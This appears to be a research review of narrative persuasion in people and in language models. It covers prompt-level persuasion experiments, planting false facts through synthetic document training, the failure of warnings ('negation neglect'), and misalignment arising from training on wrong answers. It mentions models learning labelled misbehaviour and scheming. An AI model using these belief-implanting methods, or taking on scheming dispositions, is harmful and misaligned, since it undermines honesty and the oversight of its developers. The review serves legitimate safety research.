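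That second possibility is a problem for all the correlational evidence. Someone who already fears psychiatric patients may find "Murder at the Mall" more gripping for that reason. Green and Brock tested this with 50 students whose beliefs they had recorded five to nine weeks earlier. Those beliefs did not predict absorption, but absorption did predict how much the students' beliefs about psychiatric patients and a just world changed. The design is good, but the sample was too small to settle the matter. A study of 50 people would miss a real correlation of .3 between earlier beliefs and absorption more than 40% of the time. Green and Appel also suggest that readers whose own experience contradicts a story may first become critical and then lose their absorption.

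The links also vary between audiences. Xu and colleagues had people read either a story about Alisha and Jason, working parents in Denver who struggle to find affordable childcare, or a non-narrative argument for the same policies. The figures below are differences between the story and the non-narrative message, in standard deviations.

| Readers | Difference in absorption | Difference in counterarguing |
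|---|---|---|
| 1,747 US adults | −0.12 | +0.16 |
| 297 US state legislators | −0.01 (not reliable) | +0.32 |
| 500 online participants | +0.34 | −0.07 (not reliable) |

Only the online participants, who most resemble the people psychologists usually study, found the story more absorbing. Among the legislators, the story increased counterarguing and made them less willing to campaign for the policies, which fits the idea that objections block persuasion. The results from the larger sample of adults fit that idea less well, because the story increased counterarguing across the whole sample but raised support among people who had opposed the policies beforehand.

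Questionnaires about counterarguing may also exaggerate its importance. In all three samples, people who reported more of it supported the policies much less, with correlations from −.66 to −.88. The strongest correlation is so close to −1 that the questions may have measured little more than whether people disagreed with the message. Xu and colleagues asked about absorption and counterarguing in the same set of questions, so they could not tell which came first.

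A message may not become more persuasive even if readers actually raise fewer objections to it. *Strategic Storytelling* reports three experiments in which combining facts with a story could either strengthen or weaken the facts' effect. One would expect both results if stories reduce every kind of scrutiny, because weak facts benefit when readers examine them less closely, while strong facts may lose some of their force.

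The health research gave little sign that stories work best on people who start out opposed. *Metacognitive approach to narrative persuasion* (Walter, Bilandzic and colleagues, 2021) reports mixed evidence on political and moral subjects. In research it describes, a story about the death penalty removed the usual link between people's politics and their support for it, but an engaging story about gay marriage did not change conservatives' views. In another experiment, stories about gender equality and sexual minority rights made Muslims born in the Netherlands more open to such norms, but statistics worked better with Muslims living there who were born in Muslim countries. Walter and colleagues note that the Dutch-born group may have been more favourable from the start.

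### Ease of understanding as a rival explanation

People tend to like and trust information that is easy to take in, so stories might persuade simply because they are easier to follow, even if they don't absorb anyone. Bullock, Shulman and Huskey (2021), in *Narratives are Persuasive Because They are Easier to Understand*, tested this idea with 554 students. Most of them listened to a recording about the dangers of too much caffeine, which was either a story about a person who overdoses or similar facts in paragraphs arranged in random order. The researchers added white noise to about half the recordings to make them harder to follow.

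Students rated the story 0.21 points easier to follow than the list on a 7-point scale. Those who found their message easier to follow were also more persuaded on four of the five outcomes, such as how serious they thought an overdose would be. But the story was no more persuasive than the list on any of the five, and students rated the list as slightly more persuasive (5.60 against 5.38 out of 7). The results therefore support a weaker claim than the title makes, that stories are easier to follow and that ease is associated with persuasion. In this experiment, either the story's advantage in ease was too small to make it more persuasive, or something else about the story cancelled it out.

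Defenders of transportation can reply that ease is part of absorption. Walter and colleagues note that the Transportation Scale includes an item on whether readers could "easily picture" the events, so a high score partly reflects how easy the story was to follow. If so, Bullock and colleagues have identified a component of transportation rather than a rival to it. But because the scale mixes ease with the rest of absorption, researchers cannot use it to show that absorption does anything beyond making a text easier.

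Walter and colleagues also found that ease doesn't always help. They gave 204 people, and later another 558, a terminally ill woman's account of her decision to seek physician-assisted suicide, in either clear or blurred type. The blurred version was harder to read but made no reliable overall difference to attitudes in either experiment. In the first, it left readers less certain of their views. Finding the text difficult was also linked to a different response among readers who had started with strong opinions, but not among ambivalent ones. These results suggest that ease isn't a complete explanation, though a familiar story structure might help in ways that clear type does not.

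### What the mechanism requires of a reader

If stories persuade because people understand them easily or care about the characters, resistance may have little to do with it. If they persuade by lowering resistance, that advantage depends on features of the reader, whether the reader is a person or a language model:

- A prior attitude to defend. Without one, an argument meets no opposition that a story could avoid.
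- The ability to reject a claim after understanding it. On Gilbert's account this is a separate step that takes effort, and an absorbed reader tends to skip it. A reader who cannot take that step at all has nothing to skip, and would accept a false statement as readily from an essay as from a story.
- Limited attention, if Slater and Rouner are right about why objections fall. Following the story has to use up something that the reader would need in order to object.
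- A sense of being persuaded, if Moyer-Gusé is right. Hiding the purpose of a message helps only with a reader who would otherwise notice that purpose and react against it.

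## Stories and arguments placed in a model's prompt

Researchers can look for some of these features by putting a text in a model's prompt, which is the closest a model comes to reading one message as a person does. They ask the model a question, give it the text and ask again. They can record the first answer in a separate conversation so that it cannot influence the second, whereas people remember what they said before. They can also test the story and the essay on exactly the same model. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can look for objections at the point where they might affect the answer, while Green and Brock could only ask students to find fault afterwards.

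Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, ran experiments of this kind on six models. They used 1,236 yes-or-no questions about general knowledge, medicine and hate speech, and argued for the wrong answer in up to four messages. After each message they asked the question again in a separate prompt and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no", because a model's answer can change even when its written reply rejects the message. On average, GPT-4o-mini avoided switching from a right answer to a wrong one on 71.7% of questions, and the much smaller Llama 3.2-3B on 3.5%. The messages included logical and emotional appeals, but the published scores average them together, so the two kinds can't be compared.

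### Facts against storytelling

A direct test of the human findings would give a model a story and an essay with the same content and compare how each changes its answers. Such a test is hard to find. The closest is *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), in which one model spent ten rounds trying to change another's answers to 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that some models accept and others refuse. The persuader had to rely on facts, data and research in one condition and on empathy in another, where its instructions suggested telling concrete stories about people from vulnerable groups.

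Each cell in the table gives the figure for facts first, then the figure for empathy. The middle column shows how far, on average, the model moved from its first position on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model being persuaded | Stated answer changed | Movement in agreement | Chosen action changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 72.7% / 65.7% | 29.4 / 27.0 | 43.3% / 41.7% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 27.2% / 29.3% | 19.6 / 14.8 | 37.8% / 36.7% |
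| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% / 24.4% | 8.6 / 12.2 | 19.4% / 22.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 37.8% / 38.3% | 18.8 / 16.7 | 25.0% / 21.7% |

Averaged over the four models, facts did better on all three measures, but never by more than 1.4 points. GPT-5's stated answers show a larger gap of seven points. With three runs of each question, or about 180 conversations per figure, a gap that size could easily arise by chance.

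The findings in humans predict that stories have a slight advantage in changing dispositions, but this experiment showed no sign of one. This isn't strong evidence against the prediction, because an experiment of this size could miss an advantage as small as the one found in humans. The persuaders also wrote their own messages, so the facts may have been better chosen than the stories, and they were only encouraged to tell stories, not required to. Half the questions asked whether to fulfil a request, which is quite different from an attitude.

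*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) gives slightly more support to reasons than to feelings. Adding details to a moral dilemma typically made models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to choose the option that broke a moral rule. Details about consequences had the largest average effect, followed by emotional details and details about relationships. But new consequences change the dilemma itself, so a model that takes them into account has not necessarily given in to persuasion.

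### Stories against no story

Other experiments measure whether a story has any effect at all. Großmann, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *The Power of Stories*, had four copies of Llama 3.1 70B play a game about sharing. In each of five rounds, every player received ten tokens and put some number *t* into a common pool. The pool grew by half and the players split it equally, so a player's payoff for the round was

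10 − *t* + 1.5 × (total contributions) / 4

In a public goods game played by language models, a player who contributes a token gets back only 0.375 of it, although the group gains overall. Players received a summary of a story about cooperation, one of two nonsense stories, an instruction to maximise their own reward, or nothing. Groups whose players all received the same story about teamwork contributed more than groups given a nonsense story or the selfish instruction. When players in the same group received different prompts, those with the selfish instruction earned the most.

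This looks like narrative persuasion, and it affected choices as well as stated opinions. However, the prompt introduced each story with the words "Your behavior is influenced by the following bedtime story", so the model may have been following that instruction. The study also did not compare the stories with an essay on cooperation. Großmann and colleagues note that the stories contained many words about teamwork, as an essay would have, and they do not regard the result as human-like priming. *Bad company corrupts good morals* (2026) considers immersion more directly, as a possible influence on how negative narratives affect moral decisions, but its basic comparison is also with a prompt that contains no narrative.

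### What non-narrative text can do

Expository text can change a model's stated opinions even when nobody is trying to persuade it. Geng and colleagues gave models up to 80,000 words of writing by, or about, political and historical figures, then asked them 51 survey questions on subjects such as gun control. Grok 4 changed sides on 27.2% of the questions, Claude 4 Sonnet on 18.4% and GPT-5 on 13.5%. Stated opinions generally moved towards the politics of the text.

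The researchers then tested which parts of a text mattered. When they blanked out the 200 sentences most closely related to each survey question, Grok 4 still changed its answer in 90% of cases with conservative texts. They conclude that the general framing of a long text has more influence than specific information. But Grok 4 also changed its answer in 90% of cases when it received only those 200 sentences. Each figure covers just 30 cases, and other conditions gave lower figures. Still, a set of extracted sentences seems able to change a model's answers about as often as a much longer connected text. Repeating the experiment with a story would test absorption more directly.

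*What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024), an early experiment, made models choose between real web pages that disagreed, for example about whether the sweetener aspartame is linked to cancer. A page's relevance to the question affected the models' choices much more than its style, and scientific references or a confident tone had no effect or a slightly negative one. *MillStone* (2025) objects that the wording of those prompts may have biased the answers. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) cites other work in which a persuasive tone influenced models, much as it does people.

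If relevance matters most, a story in a prompt should influence a model less than an argument does. An essay on whether AI systems should accept shutdown repeats the terms of the question, while a story about a hospital scheduling program may never mention the general issue. The findings on human readers give no reason to expect this difference.

Models also differ a great deal in what persuades them. When Huang and colleagues added statistics to their messages, GPT-4o-mini's resistance on medical questions fell from 42.9% to 28.2%, but Mistral 7B's rose from 4.7% to 21.5%. *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (2025) found, in a case study of GPT-4o, that the best strategy depended on the claim. A test of stories against essays on one model and one subject would therefore be weak evidence of how other models respond.

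### Fiction as a source of facts

People pick up false statements from fiction, and models can do something similar even after a warning. For *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) wrote documents about invented government agencies, crimes and natural disasters in the style of various websites. In one fan-fiction example, a woman thinks about an institute's $9.5 billion budget while she waits for help with her son's care. The researchers labelled each document with a web address, mixed it with irrelevant pages and told the models to disregard untrustworthy sources.

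In the first task, only an unreliable document contained the answer, so the model should have declined to answer. When that document was fan fiction, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to decline 71.3% of the time, and GPT-4o and o3 each failed 99.8% of the time. Models did much better when a reliable source contradicted the story. When that source was an encyclopedia article, GPT-4o failed to give the article's answer in 24.3% of cases and o3 in 2.8%.

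The third task was to write a factual summary from one reliable and one unreliable document. The figures below show how often the unreliable document influenced the summary, averaged over three sources for the reliable document (*Encyclopaedia Britannica*, *The New York Times* and Wikipedia).

| Unreliable source | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o4-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts | 70.6% | 62.6% | 73.3% | 72.5% |
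| Fan fiction | 39.0% | 13.8% | 37.9% | 52.5% |
| Unattributed conspiratorial text | 27.6% | 8.9% | 28.0% | 42.7% |

Fan fiction influenced every model's summaries more than the conspiratorial text did, and less than Reddit posts did. Its story form might have made it more influential, but so might its named source and lack of ranting. The ranking could just as well reflect how much credibility the models assign to each website.

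The subjects were invented, so the models knew nothing that could contradict a document. *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026), by contrast, mostly used claims that a model had reason to doubt, such as that Apple was founded in 1995 by Bill Gates. Before any special training, Qwen3-8B went along with the false claim in 30% of its answers in one test, but it did so without naming the prompt as its source in only 8%. It almost never held to a claim after a user had challenged it twice (0.6% of conversations).

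Sutradhar and Roger also used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words. Words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared far more often right after the model processed a false claim than after a true one. So this model could process a claim and still represent it as false, at least when the claim was in a prompt. A model needs this ability, among others, before its resistance can be lowered.

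One paper mentions in passing that models act on false facts more when the facts come in a narrative style. That would go against the findings in humans, where stories have no clear advantage in changing beliefs. But the paper gives no figures for this, and most of its experiments use models the researchers had trained to accept such claims.

### Counting a model's objections

A researcher could measure counterarguing in a reasoning model by counting the objections the model writes between reading a text and answering. If stories work by lowering resistance, the model should write fewer objections to a story than to a matched essay, and the difference in objections should explain any difference in its answers.

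Some evidence suggests that a model's written reasoning affects how much a text influences it. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier research in which reasoning models were harder to persuade. In the SMeL Test, reasoning models were also much better at choosing the reliable source when two documents conflicted.

A model can write an objection and then fail to act on it. While planning one summary, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that "Fanfiction is creative writing, not a factual source", but it then included a grant programme that only the fan fiction mentioned. Ahdritz and Kleiman describe this as a common failure, in which the model identifies an unreliable source early in its reasoning and gradually loses track of the warning. Counting objections would therefore have wrongly scored the model as resistant.

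A model can also stop raising objections in its reasoning without changing what it accepts. Sutradhar and Roger rewarded a model for using a false fact without mentioning that it came from the prompt. They warn that this may have taught the model to stop mentioning the source without strengthening its belief in the fact. Companies that train a model on its written reasoning could accidentally cause the same problem.

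People who repeatedly state an attitude tend to become more resistant to persuasion. But when Huang and colleagues asked language models to rate their confidence along with each answer, resistance fell in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and question set.

Counting the objections in a model's reasoning would be more useful if researchers also edited them, which cannot be done with people. They could delete objections or insert new ones, then let the model continue from the edited version. If its answer stayed the same, the objections were probably not what protected it from persuasion.

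### Models that play the reader

A researcher can also ask a model to answer as a particular person would after reading a story. The answer is then openly an imitation, and it may draw on what psychologists report about readers as well as on what readers write.

Simulated readers would have to match more than the direction of an average effect to be useful stand-ins for people. Non-narrative messages sometimes persuade better, so a simulation that always favoured the story would get the average direction right but could still mislead someone choosing between two real messages. Researchers build simulations of persuasion, as in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), but how closely simulated readers match real ones in their responses to stories and arguments remains an open question.

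A result from Huang and colleagues shows how a simulation might go wrong. They gave models system prompts (standing instructions) describing traits such as low self-esteem, and GPT-4o-mini's resistance fell by an average of 19.2 points. In the human research they cite, people with moderate self-esteem were the most open to persuasion, and those with low self-esteem were less so. GPT-4o-mini's result instead fits the popular idea that insecure people are easily led. The other models responded differently, and Huang and colleagues do not claim to have reproduced human psychology.

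Models may also imitate people without being asked to, and this may affect their answers. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) tested four models on posts that tell a personal story and end by asking whether the narrator was in the wrong. When the researchers replaced the question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the models changed some verdicts from blaming nobody to blaming the narrator. This resembles reactance, in which people who feel pushed toward a view resist it. But the models may only have learned that readers of such posts distrust narrators who insist on their innocence.

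Even a perfect simulation would not show that the story had persuaded the model, because the two experiments ask for different probabilities:

*P*(the reader's answer | a description of the reader, the story)

*P*(the model's answer as the Assistant | the story)

A model can predict that a moving story will persuade a hesitant parent to accept a vaccine, even if the story doesn't change the model's own answer about the vaccine, just as a psychologist can make that prediction without changing their mind. To find out whether the story affected the model, a researcher would have to ask the Assistant about the vaccine without assigning it a role, and compare its answers with and without the story in the prompt.

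## What training does in place of counterarguing

A model that reasons before answering a prompt can write down objections to what it has read, but during training on documents it only predicts the text and never writes anything. If stories persuade people by keeping them from objecting, they can have the same advantage in training only if something in that process has the same effect as an objection.

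### One training step

At each position in a document, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, *z*. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

*p*(v) = exp(*z*(v)) / Σ exp(*z*(u))

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If the actual next token is *y*, the loss is

*L* = −log *p*(y) = −*z*(y) + log Σ exp(*z*(u))

The gradient measures how the loss would change if each score increased slightly. It is *p*(v) − 1 for the actual next token and *p*(v) for every other token. The algorithm moves each score in the direction opposite to its gradient, so the actual token's score rises and all the others fall.

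Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of .60 and "Rome" .02 after the words "The Eiffel Tower is in", with the remaining .38 spread over thousands of other tokens. One training document continues with "Paris" and another with "Rome". The table shows what a single training step on each document would do if the algorithm could change the scores directly and moved each one by a tenth of its gradient.

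| Actual next token | Probability before | Loss | Gradient on its score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | .60 | 0.51 | −0.40 | .610 |
| "Rome" | .02 | 3.91 | −0.98 | .023 |

Both sentences become more probable. The step on the false one also lowers "Paris" from .60 to .58.

The calculation doesn't take into account whether a sentence is true. The model's existing knowledge affects it by setting the starting probabilities, but this makes the push towards the false sentence stronger (0.98 against 0.40). A person who finds a claim surprising has more reason to argue with it, whereas the training rule makes a larger correction towards a claim to which the model assigned a low probability. Existing knowledge still slows learning of the false claim, because "Rome" starts with a much lower probability and needs many more steps to become the likely answer.

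In a real model, the algorithm changes each weight according to that weight's effect on the scores. A small enough step still makes the document more probable. In practice, each step usually averages over many documents, so a document about Paris could cancel the effect of one about Rome, but this happens without the model judging either document.

The training rule has no separate rejection step like the one in Gilbert's account, so a story has no act of acceptance or rejection to weaken. An exciting plot also doesn't use up attention the model needed for objecting, since the algorithm applies the same formula to every token. Reward-based post-training works differently, because it scores text the model itself has written. But Anthropic used the document loss to train on its stories and constitution documents, and for that kind of training, the theory that stories lower resistance gives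 no reason to expect stories to do better than essays.

A defender of the theory could reply that the model may evaluate a document while processing it. Sutradhar and Roger found internal signs of words such as "false" after a false claim in a prompt, and similar signs might appear during training. The loss has no term for these signs, so they could affect learning only indirectly, by influencing which weights the algorithm changes and therefore where the new behaviour appears later.

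### Learning something for only one kind of text

That indirect route could still matter a lot. A model can learn that wizards cast spells in fantasy novels and still tell a user that magic isn't real. If what it learns from a story applies only to fiction, the Assistant will hardly change, and it may look as if the model had resisted the story.

A toy model makes the point clearer. Its numbers are invented. Suppose a model has some tendency to portray AI systems as resisting shutdown, and that the strength of this trait in each kind of text depends on a score:

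score = part shared by all genres + part for this genre

probability of the trait = 1 / (1 + exp(−score))

The Assistant's conversations count as one genre and fiction as another. Both start with a probability of .05, or a score of about −2.94. Training on stories raises the score in fiction by 4, but it raises the Assistant's score only by the shared part of that gain.

| | Rise in the Assistant's score | Probability in fiction | Probability in the Assistant |
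|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | .05 | .05 |
| Half the gain is shared | 2 | .74 | .28 |
| A tenth of the gain is shared | 0.4 | .74 | .07 |

The two trained models write the same fiction, but one is four times as likely as the other to show the trait as the Assistant. If training on essays raises the score in essays by only 3, but half of that gain is shared, the trait's probability reaches .51 in essays, below the .74 in fiction, and .19 in the Assistant. These essays would change the Assistant more than stories that share a tenth of their gain.

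A prediction about stories and essays therefore depends on how much each genre shares with the Assistant and how much it teaches about the trait, neither of which involves absorption. In *Alignment Pretraining*, fiction-based documents had less effect than targeted ones. One explanation the paper offers is that many of the tokens in stories describe scenery, plot and other characters, so stories may teach less about the trait.

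Real models have no neat division into shared and separate parts, but researchers can measure something close to sharing. After a small step of size *η* on text A, the loss on text B changes by approximately

Δ*L*(B) ≈ −*η* × ∇*L*(A) · ∇*L*(B)

Here ∇*L* is the list of gradients for all the model's weights, and the dot means multiplying two such lists entry by entry and adding the results. Training on A also makes B more probable when the two lists point in similar directions, but barely changes B's probability when they are at right angles.

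Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, showed that earlier training can change this alignment. They gave famous people random aliases, then trained a model on questions and answers about the aliases and on definitions saying who each alias was. Each definition began with one of two meaningless tags. Definitions with one tag always agreed with the answers (if an alias was defined as Cleopatra, the answers described a queen), while those with the other tag never did. The researchers then trained the model on definitions of new aliases, without any questions. When tested on these aliases, the model relied more on definitions with the reliable tag.

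The model had learned to predict both sets of definitions about equally well, so the sets differed in how much the model used them elsewhere, as the toy model describes. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also found that, before the model had trained on the new definitions, the gradients for those with the reliable tag were already more closely aligned with the gradients for the matching questions.

This is the best evidence that a model can discount a source during training, and it resembles a person's distrust of an unreliable speaker. But earlier training had established the discount before the model encountered the new definitions, so there would be no moment of doubt for an absorbing story to interrupt. The effect was also small and came from artificial data. In one test, definitions with a completely new tag did better than those with the reliable tag, and the researchers could not explain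 why.

Fiction might work like one of these tags. Events in a novel seldom help predict what an encyclopedia or a newspaper will report, so pretraining could teach a model to keep facts it learns from fiction separate from other facts. But novels may help predict how people talk and behave in other texts, in which case their effect on the model's dispositions could spread widely. Both ideas are conjectures. Neither follows from transportation theory, and the first predicts that stories would teach facts less well than expository text does.

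To tie learning to a tag, Sutradhar and Roger wrote documents about thousands of false facts and trained Qwen3-8B to predict each document after a tag containing its fact. They then put new false facts in the tag. After training on 10,000 facts, the model acted on a new fact without mentioning where it came from in 86% of its answers to simple questions, compared with 9% before training.

They also asked the trained model whether things were real or fictional, including well-known inventions such as Hogwarts and names they had made up. It kept most of its ability to tell them apart. Ordinary synthetic document fine-tuning, with one false fact and no tag, damaged that ability. So a model can learn to treat claims as true in one setting while keeping its general ability to tell what is real. But the tag was identical every time and the training data included ordinary questions without it, while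 genre is a much less consistent signal.

### Disclaimers and fiction labels

The simplest way to confine a claim to fiction would be to say in the training text that the claim is false. Slocum, Minder and colleagues tried this in *Believe It or Not* (2025), as part of a larger study of beliefs implanted by synthetic document fine-tuning. In their main experiments, they trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 documents about a false claim, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. The documents imitated news articles, textbooks, academic papers and similar texts.

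The researchers tested whether a model would apply an implanted claim as well as repeat it. For example, they trained one copy of the model on the claim that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, then asked it to write code for a smart oven and estimate a bakery's equipment costs. They also told models to scrutinise what they had learned, and had another model argue against it. The implanted beliefs usually survived, except when they contradicted basic knowledge.

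In one version of the experiment, every document opened with a warning that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. Another version added a summary of the claim and pointed out which parts were wrong. The warnings weakened belief in "egregious" claims, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law, but had little effect on belief in plausible ones. Yet when the researchers showed models the documents and asked whether they were trustworthy, the models easily recognised that the documents were false.

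The models could recognise the falsehood when asked, but training did not make use of that ability. This differs from gullibility and from forgetting the label, either of which could lead a person to disbelieve labelled falsehoods only when they were absurd. Slocum and colleagues leave open whether a model fails to notice during training that a document is false, or notices and learns the claim anyway.

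Instructions to pretend worked much better. The researchers replaced the documents with example conversations. They began each one by stating that a set of facts was false and telling the model to talk to the user as if it were true. When they removed the instruction and tested the model as usual, it no longer believed the claims. A similar instruction at the top of ordinary documents prevented belief in egregious claims but only partly reduced belief in others.

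Slocum and colleagues think the conversations changed how the model plays a role but not its usual truthful answers. In the toy model, almost none of the gain would be shared. The model had learned to assert the claim without objection whenever the role called for it, so the claim's failure to take hold only looks like resistance. If a model treats fiction as pretence, this suggests that stories would have a smaller effect on the Assistant. That inference calls for caution because the result was weaker with documents, which is how stories usually reach a model.

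The researchers also varied how credible the documents looked by rewriting them to name well-known people and institutions, invented ones, or none. Belief was about the same in all three cases. This seems to conflict with Krasheninnikov and colleagues' results, but their tags predicted reliability perfectly. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues weakened that link until the tags predicted nothing, the model stopped distinguishing between them. A university's name is probably a much weaker guide than the original tags to whether the next sentence is true.

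Later work found the same neglect of warnings even when the claims were highly implausible. *Epistemic Goggles* (Penman, 2026) describes experiments in which Mayne and colleagues (2026) trained models on about 10,000 synthetic documents claiming that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. Each document appeared between strongly worded notices that none of it had happened. The models came to believe the claim anyway, an effect Mayne and colleagues named Negation Neglect.

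The effect also appeared in behaviour. A model trained on demonstrations of misbehaviour labelled as forbidden adopted the behaviour at nearly the same rate as a model trained on the same demonstrations without the label. This is more direct evidence about dispositions than a false belief about a singer. If it extends to stories, a narrator's disapproval of a scheming machine might do little to stop a model from learning to scheme.

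Penman used Qwen3-8B to repeat the comparison for false claims. The table shows how often the model identified the planted claims as fictional when asked about them. The last column gives the results for Penman's own method, which used unlabelled documents but altered the gradients during training.

| Set of claims | No label | Notices saying the text is false | No label, altered gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
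| Sheeran | 22% | 22% | 94% |
| Dentist | 30% | 0% | 76% |
| Novelists | 1% | 1% | 89% |
| Mixed | 7% | 12% | 94% |

The notices did not consistently help. They appeared to do harm in the "Dentist" set, but this is uncertain because the unlabelled figure varied widely between runs. In the last column, small additional networks adjusted each change to the weights. Penman had trained these networks to imitate the changes that would make the model answer as it does when told in a prompt that the material is fictional. With this adjustment, the model learned the claim in the documents and, most of the time, that the claim was fictional.

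Penman's results come from one small model, but they show that such a model can store a claim as fictional. Ordinary training apparently doesn't lead it to do so. A model could achieve a low loss by learning to treat Sheeran's win as true only in documents that carry a notice. Penman reports that Mayne and colleagues found this solution possible but unstable, and further training moved the model away from it. Penman suggests that this may be partly because a notice contains few tokens compared with the document. Nearly every other token pushes the model towards predicting a world in which Sheeran won.

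Krasheninnikov and colleagues found a similar but smaller result in a side experiment. They trained a model on statements that an alias "is" or "is not" a certain person. When they asked directly who the alias was, the model's answers showed that it had learned more from the "is" statements. The "is" statements had no such advantage on questions about attributes, such as the country where the person lived.

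This superficially matches the research on people, whose beliefs usually changed just as much when a story was labeled fiction. But Green and Brock's readers had no particular reason to reject a story about a murder in a mall just because someone had invented it. The notices in the model experiments gave a much stronger warning by stating that the claims were false. A researcher might have predicted from the human findings that a "fiction" label would have little effect, but could not have inferred the same about an explicit denial.

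Such a notice can influence an answer directly when it is in the prompt, whereas in training it affects the outcome only by changing the weights. Penman writes that models have no trouble following these notices when the document is in the prompt. Ahdritz and Kleiman's results suggest that this is too strong, since models often used fan fiction in a prompt despite a general warning about untrustworthy sources.

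A factual-looking document with a notice attached is also not much like fiction. The synthetic documents about Sheeran included Reddit threads in which people argued about his £4 million training facility, and only the notices marked the documents as untrue. A short story shows its genre throughout, in its dialogue, narration and invented names, so a model has many more tokens from which to learn that the events are fictional. The failure of the notices therefore doesn't show that models ignore the difference between a story and a report.

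### Training against what a model already believes

People resist messages partly because they already hold views, and a model's existing knowledge does affect what it learns. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, training instilled a false claim more easily if the original model had found it more probable. They measured that probability for 24 false claims by offering the original model a true and a false answer and recording how much probability it gave the false one. On most tests of belief, this accounted for about 60% of the variation in how well training instilled the claim.

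They also asked the original model to rate each claim's plausibility from 1 to 10, and these ratings predicted the outcome much less well than the probability itself. If the model had been raising objections to the documents, one might expect its stated opinion of a claim to be a fairly good predictor. The result fits the simpler idea that some claims start with a lower probability and need more training. Most claims began to take hold after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and the least plausible ones benefited from more.

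Objections can come after training, when someone questions the model. The copy that had learned the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. This is one of the closest parallels to human counterarguing in these experiments, but it happened only because the question invited criticism. For most other claims, telling a model to think longer or more critically made little difference. In a separate test, a reasoning model switched between the false claim and the true one while reasoning in at most about 10% of cases.

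Slocum and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of a smaller version of Llama. It could separate most implanted falsehoods from true statements, though not the most plausible ones. Part of the signal came from features connected with hypothetical scenarios, so a model may represent an implanted claim somewhat like a supposition while still acting on it. The researchers warn that the difference could also come from how they wrote the documents, so it doesn't necessarily mean the model disbelieves the claims.

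Disbelief that persists after training may have its own consequences. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. They sorted the answers into five levels of wrongness. In their trivia examples, a mildly wrong answer puts the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, and an extremely wrong one has it floating in the Gulf of Mexico. None of the answers was meant to be harmful.

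The researchers then asked unrelated questions designed to reveal harmful attitudes and behaviour. After training on the mildest mathematical errors, 4% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with more than 60% after training on the most extreme errors. The pattern held in all four subjects, with more misalignment where the training answers had been less believable to the original model. The trained models gave wrong answers when they wrote freely, but still assigned more probability to the right answer in multiple-choice questions.

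Villegas-Suarez and colleagues attribute the misalignment to this conflict between what a model asserts and what it still represents as true. A rival explanation is that the model learned to play a liar or a prankster, because extremely wrong answers sound like something such a character would say. Their measurements also fit this explanation, since internal signs of dishonesty, overconfidence and Machiavellianism all rose as the training data became more wrong. The two explanations are hard to separate when the most unbelievable answers are also the most absurd.

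A second experiment avoids some of this problem by changing one fact at a time. The researchers chose 12 recent events for which the model strongly preferred the true outcome, and had a model write two sets of answers asserting the same false outcome for each event. For the first set, they instructed it to assert the false outcome and never admit that it was false. For the second, they described a coherent world in which that outcome had happened, along with its consequences, and told the model that it knew this to be true. They removed the instructions before training, leaving only questions and answers.

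Training on the coherent world led to less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. It also changed the model's beliefs more deeply, as measured by a probe, a simple classifier that estimates from internal activity whether the model represents a statement as true. Among models trained on the instructed answers, those that kept more belief in the true outcome gave more misaligned answers (*r* = .96 on one set of questions and .77 on another). But belief cannot be the whole explanation, because models trained on the coherent world tended to be less misaligned even when the probe measured the same amount of remaining belief.

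A person who recites a claim under orders while privately thinking it false has resisted persuasion, and their disbelief limits what the message can do. The earlier belief also survived in the instructed models. But the models that kept more of their old belief behaved worse on questions unrelated to the disputed fact, which transportation theory gives no reason to expect.

Narrative persuasion may not explain why the coherent world, a connected account of events, produced deeper belief than bare assertion. In direct comparisons, stories had no clear advantage in changing people's beliefs, so the human findings gave no reason to expect this result. The training examples were answers to questions about an alternative world and did not necessarily have characters or a plot. The two sets of instructions also differed in whether they told the model that the claim was true, which could have affected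 how convincing the answers sounded. To find out whether narrative made the difference, researchers would need to train models on equally confident accounts of the same false outcome, some written as stories and others as explanations.

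## Identification with characters, in readers and in models

A model can learn how characters in stories behave without behaving that way as the Assistant. Human readers are also influenced by some characters more than others, and psychologists explain part of this by how much readers identify with each character. If people identify more with characters who resemble them, and something similar happens in models, then a developer choosing training stories should consider how much the characters resemble the Assistant.

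A viewer absorbed in a film about a bank robbery may follow the robber and the detective with equal interest, but a viewer who identifies with the robber loses some awareness of themselves and wants the robber to escape. Green and Appel also describe wishful identification, the desire to be like a character, which intelligent and attractive characters evoke most.

### How much similarity matters to readers

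Researchers can change which character readers identify with by changing the perspective from which a story is told. In *Identification as a mechanism of narrative persuasion* (2012), 120 people read a story about two characters with opposing goals, told from the perspective of one or the other. The perspective affected both identification and attitudes.

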